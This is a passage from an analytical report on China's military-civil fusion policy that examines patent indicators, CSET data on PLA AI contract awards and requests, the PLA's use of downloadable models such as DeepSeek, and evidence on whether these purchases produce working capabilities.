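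Researchers could build a better indicator for AI by combining Fang and colleagues' method for identifying AI patents with Wang's method for tracing links between defence and civilian patents. This would show whether Chinese military AI draws on Chinese civilian AI, and whether it does so more than it did in 2015.

### Whether both assessments can be true

Western officials describe China's military-civil fusion system as formidable, while Chinese experts say it has fallen well short of America's. Ding argues that these assessments "cannot both be true", but whether they conflict depends on which Western claim he means.

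If the claim is about ambition, there is no conflict, because Xi can want a fully integrated system and devote a great deal of money and attention to it while his own experts report that it barely functions. Kania held both views in her 2023 testimony, calling MCF a critical enabler but saying she thought it unlikely to deliver the seamless integration the party wants. Ford's claim is also compatible with a low score, since it concerns access rather than use.

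A country can produce impressive weapons even if its military and civilian sectors are poorly integrated. Tobin and colleagues judge MCF largely by the capabilities China has gained, whereas Ding measures how much the two sectors share. If China spends enough, it can waste much of the money and still build a good satellite network. Wang's finding of large scale and low efficiency is consistent with this.

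What the Chinese experts say contradicts the claim that China has already integrated its civilian and defence sectors more closely than the United States has. Ding's evidence supports the experts, at least for the economy as a whole and for the years his data cover. Weaknesses in his individual figures make the size of the American lead uncertain, but the patent citations and the firm counts, which come from different sources, both show the United States ahead.

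## What the Chinese military's AI contracts show

Purchasing records are more recent than the national indicators, and researchers can pick out the ones that concern AI. The PLA posts many of its purchases online, including award notices, which name the winner of a contract and often state the contract's value. For their September 2025 study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They know of no larger dataset of this kind in a public study. CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues, also examined how the PLA was adopting AI.

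### Who won the contracts

In all, 3,789 organisations bid for this work and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They sorted these into SOEs, research institutions and nontraditional vendors (NTVs), meaning companies that don't report state ownership.

| | NTVs | SOEs | Research institutions |
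|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 243 | 40 | 55 |
| Contracts won | 764 | about 410 | 423 |
| Disclosed value | $100.8 million | $242.9 million | $43.4 million |
| Share of that value | 26 percent | 63 percent | 11 percent |
| Average contract with a known value | $170,048 | $747,340 | $161,438 |

(The SOE contract count is an estimate from that group's total value, average contract and share of notices without a price.)

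Both sides of the argument over MCF can cite these figures. NTVs make up nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners and won the most contracts, which supports the view that the policy is working. But SOEs took 2.4 times as much money from about half as many contracts. SOEs in the group earned about $6.1 million each on average, compared with about $415,000 for NTVs. Research institutes inside the SOEs won contracts worth $132.9 million, more than all 243 NTVs together. Of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts, eleven were SOEs or research institutions with long ties to the defence industry. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and CETC, the conglomerate that opened a laboratory with Baidu, won 90.

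Counting organisations makes NTVs look more dominant than they are, because CETC, which has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, counts the same as a small software company. Contract value is a poor guide to importance, because servers can cost far more than the algorithm that runs on them.

The SOEs' lead in value is also less certain than it looks. The three groups' totals add up to $387.1 million of the $535.5 million disclosed across all the notices. The other $148.4 million went to organisations that won a single contract, which the researchers did not classify. If NTVs received all of it, their total would be $249.2 million, slightly more than the SOEs'. If they received three-quarters, which is their share of the smaller repeat winners, their total would be about $212 million, still less than the SOEs'. The SOEs probably took the most money, but by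 a narrower margin than 63 percent to 26 percent.

All these sums are small. The 2,090 notices that list a price average about $256,000 each. Estimates of China's military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year, and even at $300 billion, the disclosed contracts would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of that spending.

### Two private firms and some universities

iFlytek Digital had the most contracts of any NTV, with 20, including one for a system to process and translate speech and another for decision-support software. Speech recognition is a civilian technology with obvious military uses, so this looks like spin-on. But the company wasn't new to state work. It belonged to iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. iFlytek had helped develop a mass voice-surveillance system for the Chinese authorities, and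 the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. McFaul and colleagues class iFlytek Digital as an NTV because it doesn't report state ownership, but they accept that many NTVs almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is a stronger case. It won six of the AI-related contracts and sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. The sale was one of the first known times a company outside the state sector supplied a complete military system, and it meets Cheung and Hagt's test of whether a private firm ever becomes the lead integrator. But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of AVIC's fighter design institute in Chengdu, and the company took large investments from two regional governments. Tengden is better evidence that people can leave a state conglomerate and compete with it than that the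 PLA has learned to use civilian technology.

The TB-001 is in service, and the Rocket Force has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. These missions are weak evidence that it uses AI, because a drone can fly them under remote control.

Universities may be the clearest sign that the supplier base extends beyond the old defence sector, because there is less doubt about what kind of organisation they are. The Seven Sons won 114 contracts, but just over half of the contracts won by research institutions went to those outside both the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rated a low risk for defence links, won five. One was for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

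### Testing the numbers

McFaul and colleagues could use only public notices, so their data omits classified purchases, which presumably include much of the most sensitive work. If those purchases go mainly to the established suppliers, NTVs have a smaller share of the PLA's AI spending than the public notices suggest.

The researchers also used broad criteria. They started with notices containing terms such as "neural network" or "unmanned", then checked the titles against a second list, which included words as general as "software", "data" and "server". An OpenAI model judged whether each purchase fitted their definition, and a person settled the disagreements. The definition includes data collection and hardware that may incorporate AI, so some winners probably sold fairly ordinary simulators or computers. A small IT company can win such work more easily than a contract for a targeting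 system, so including these purchases could inflate the NTVs' count.

NTVs and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, and SOEs won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think these win rates challenge the idea that SOEs face little competition. That would be a big change from the early 2010s, when only a quarter of defence projects went through competitive bidding. But they caution that a notice lists only the three most competitive bids. If 20 private firms bid for a contract and one of them wins, at least 17 of the losers are missing from the notice, and so from the win rates.

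The sample also inflates the win rates, because it includes only organisations that won at least twice and leaves out more than 2,000 bidders that never won. Equal rates don't show that the groups win against each other, since NTVs could be winning the small software jobs while SOEs win the large systems.

The study compares May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024 because some records for early 2023 are missing. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249. The study reports this as a 16 percent increase, but it is 20 percent. The disclosed value rose only 12.5 percent, so the PLA seems to have been signing more AI contracts without making them bigger. Defense One (2025) took the study as evidence of a growing ecosystem of small, nimble companies. The notices support growth in purchasing, but two years of data can't establish that private companies' share of it has grown.

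McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether MCF is responsible for the pattern they found. The timing suggests it could be, since 73 of the NTVs were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was making MCF a national strategy. But those were also good years for Chinese technology companies in general. One check would be to look at when similar companies that never sold to the PLA were founded. If a similar share were founded in those years, MCF probably didn't create the NTVs, though it may still have made it easier for them to sell to the military.

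### What the PLA asked for

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, intelligence, communications and targeting.

The PLA wanted software to track ships, pick out submarines in sonar data, work out the orbits of satellites and predict social unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away, and another for a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and many were more mundane, such as 130 pairs of translation glasses and a security system with over 1,000 cameras.

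Most of the requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is running cheap experiments and doesn't expect all of them to succeed. They were surprised by how openly the PLA described sensitive projects, and think it did so partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. The requests are firmer evidence of demand for civilian AI than the strategists' essays, because a procurement office has to set aside money for them. But many required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the youngest AI companies.

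A single purchase can produce a notice of intent, a request for quotations and a tender, so dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give the share of requests that led to a contract. Probasco and colleagues also caution that readers can't tell from the requests whether suppliers came up with anything workable or whether the PLA adopted it.

### A model anyone can download

Some of the requests were for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its main models for anyone to download. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that private companies had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek, based on dozens of notices posted over six months on a platform that carries about 25,000 a day. A Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post carried the same month found a dozen PLA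 tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

The PLA's use of DeepSeek doesn't by itself show that the company is part of military-civil fusion, although Jamestown treated it as a predictable result of that policy. Any army, including a foreign one, can download a public model without the help or knowledge of the company that made it. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the researchers had drawn on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is not evidence that either company is part of China's military-civil fusion.

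The PLA is buying installation in these contracts. Charles Sun's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, argues that once the model is free, suppliers compete on how quickly they can adapt it and deliver a working system, which favours small IT companies over slow conglomerates. Sun concludes that private firms deliver most military AI. That fits the number of DeepSeek contracts, but SOEs took most of the disclosed money among CSET's repeat winners, and neither dataset records whether the suppliers delivered anything.

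Evidence of real integration would be DeepSeek's own engineers tuning a model on military data, or a company giving the PLA a model it had not released. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, without giving details. A November 2026 report by two US House committees came closer to showing integration. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees also found that the PLA had explored running DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models on isolated internal networks, which it could do without further involvement from the developers.

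For chips, the PLA's partners still rely on the United States. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the Seven Sons and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that cited Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's rival chip. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the researchers had obtained theirs before the ban. The finding therefore only partly supports Ford's claim that the military gets whatever it wants.

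### Whether the purchases work

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by CSET researchers based on the procurement requests, claims more than their data support. It says that "the PLA is delivering", but its first example is drone swarms that the PLA is still developing. It also argues, reasonably, that small trials matter because an army that tests many things cheaply will learn even from the failures. The obstacles it lists include shortages of military data and the difficulty of training people to use drones in combat.

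Public demonstrations don't settle the matter. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim. The comparison is also odd, because it gives the human planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little time to plan. Nor does the system's speed show whether its assessments were any good.

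Chinese military authors are fairly open about the obstacles. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The most basic complaint was a lack of real-world data, especially from underwater and from air combat. Other writers worried that commanders don't understand AI well enough to question it, or that an enemy could feed it false signals. These writers may want research money, and Wang and colleagues warn that journals may not reflect what units do. Still, the complaints have lasted since at least June 2024, when CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found Chinese defence experts worried about military data and trustworthy AI.

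Some of the criticism is specific to DeepSeek. Jamestown cites Chinese defence researchers who found that its response times fluctuated, its results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests had used too few cases. One version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The more convincing reports of everyday use come from offices. A senior engineer at an AVIC design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

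Wang and colleagues also looked for early results and found a new Information Support Force, set up in April 2024 to run the military's networks, and the unmanned weapons in the September 2025 parade. Before the parade, the *People's Daily* praised its high level of "intelligentisation", citing the unmanned weapons, the use of simulation to rehearse the parade, and the use of AI to keep track of the equipment.

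Fraud makes contract counts even less reliable as a measure of capability. Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company with 266 employees in China's coal belt, won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts and has clearance for classified work. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. Sun writes that such violations are common. One ban isn't enough to tell how many suppliers exaggerate their abilities, but this company was prominent and had presumably passed more checks than most. Over 100 senior officers have also been purged, many of them for corruption in procurement. Sun suggests that the purges may have helped private firms, which depend less on personal connections, but he has no data to test this.

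Moving from a trial to general use seems to be the hard part. The Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s Palantir?*, a summary of an August 2026 South China Morning Post article, mentions a commentary in the PLA's newspaper complaining that different branches were developing the same AI models and that systems didn't work together. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company said tight cost control and long procurement cycles made it difficult to fund research. This is compatible with CSET's three-to-six-month deadlines, which start when the supplier signs, because a company can deliver a prototype in four months and then wait years for a large order.

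If a follow-up order does come, outsiders may never hear of it. McFaul and colleagues note that a supplier that does well on a public contract can then win others by invitation, without a public tender. Later orders are therefore most likely to be missing from the public record when a trial succeeds, and a researcher who finds a small purchase with no follow-up can't tell whether the PLA abandoned the project or classified it.
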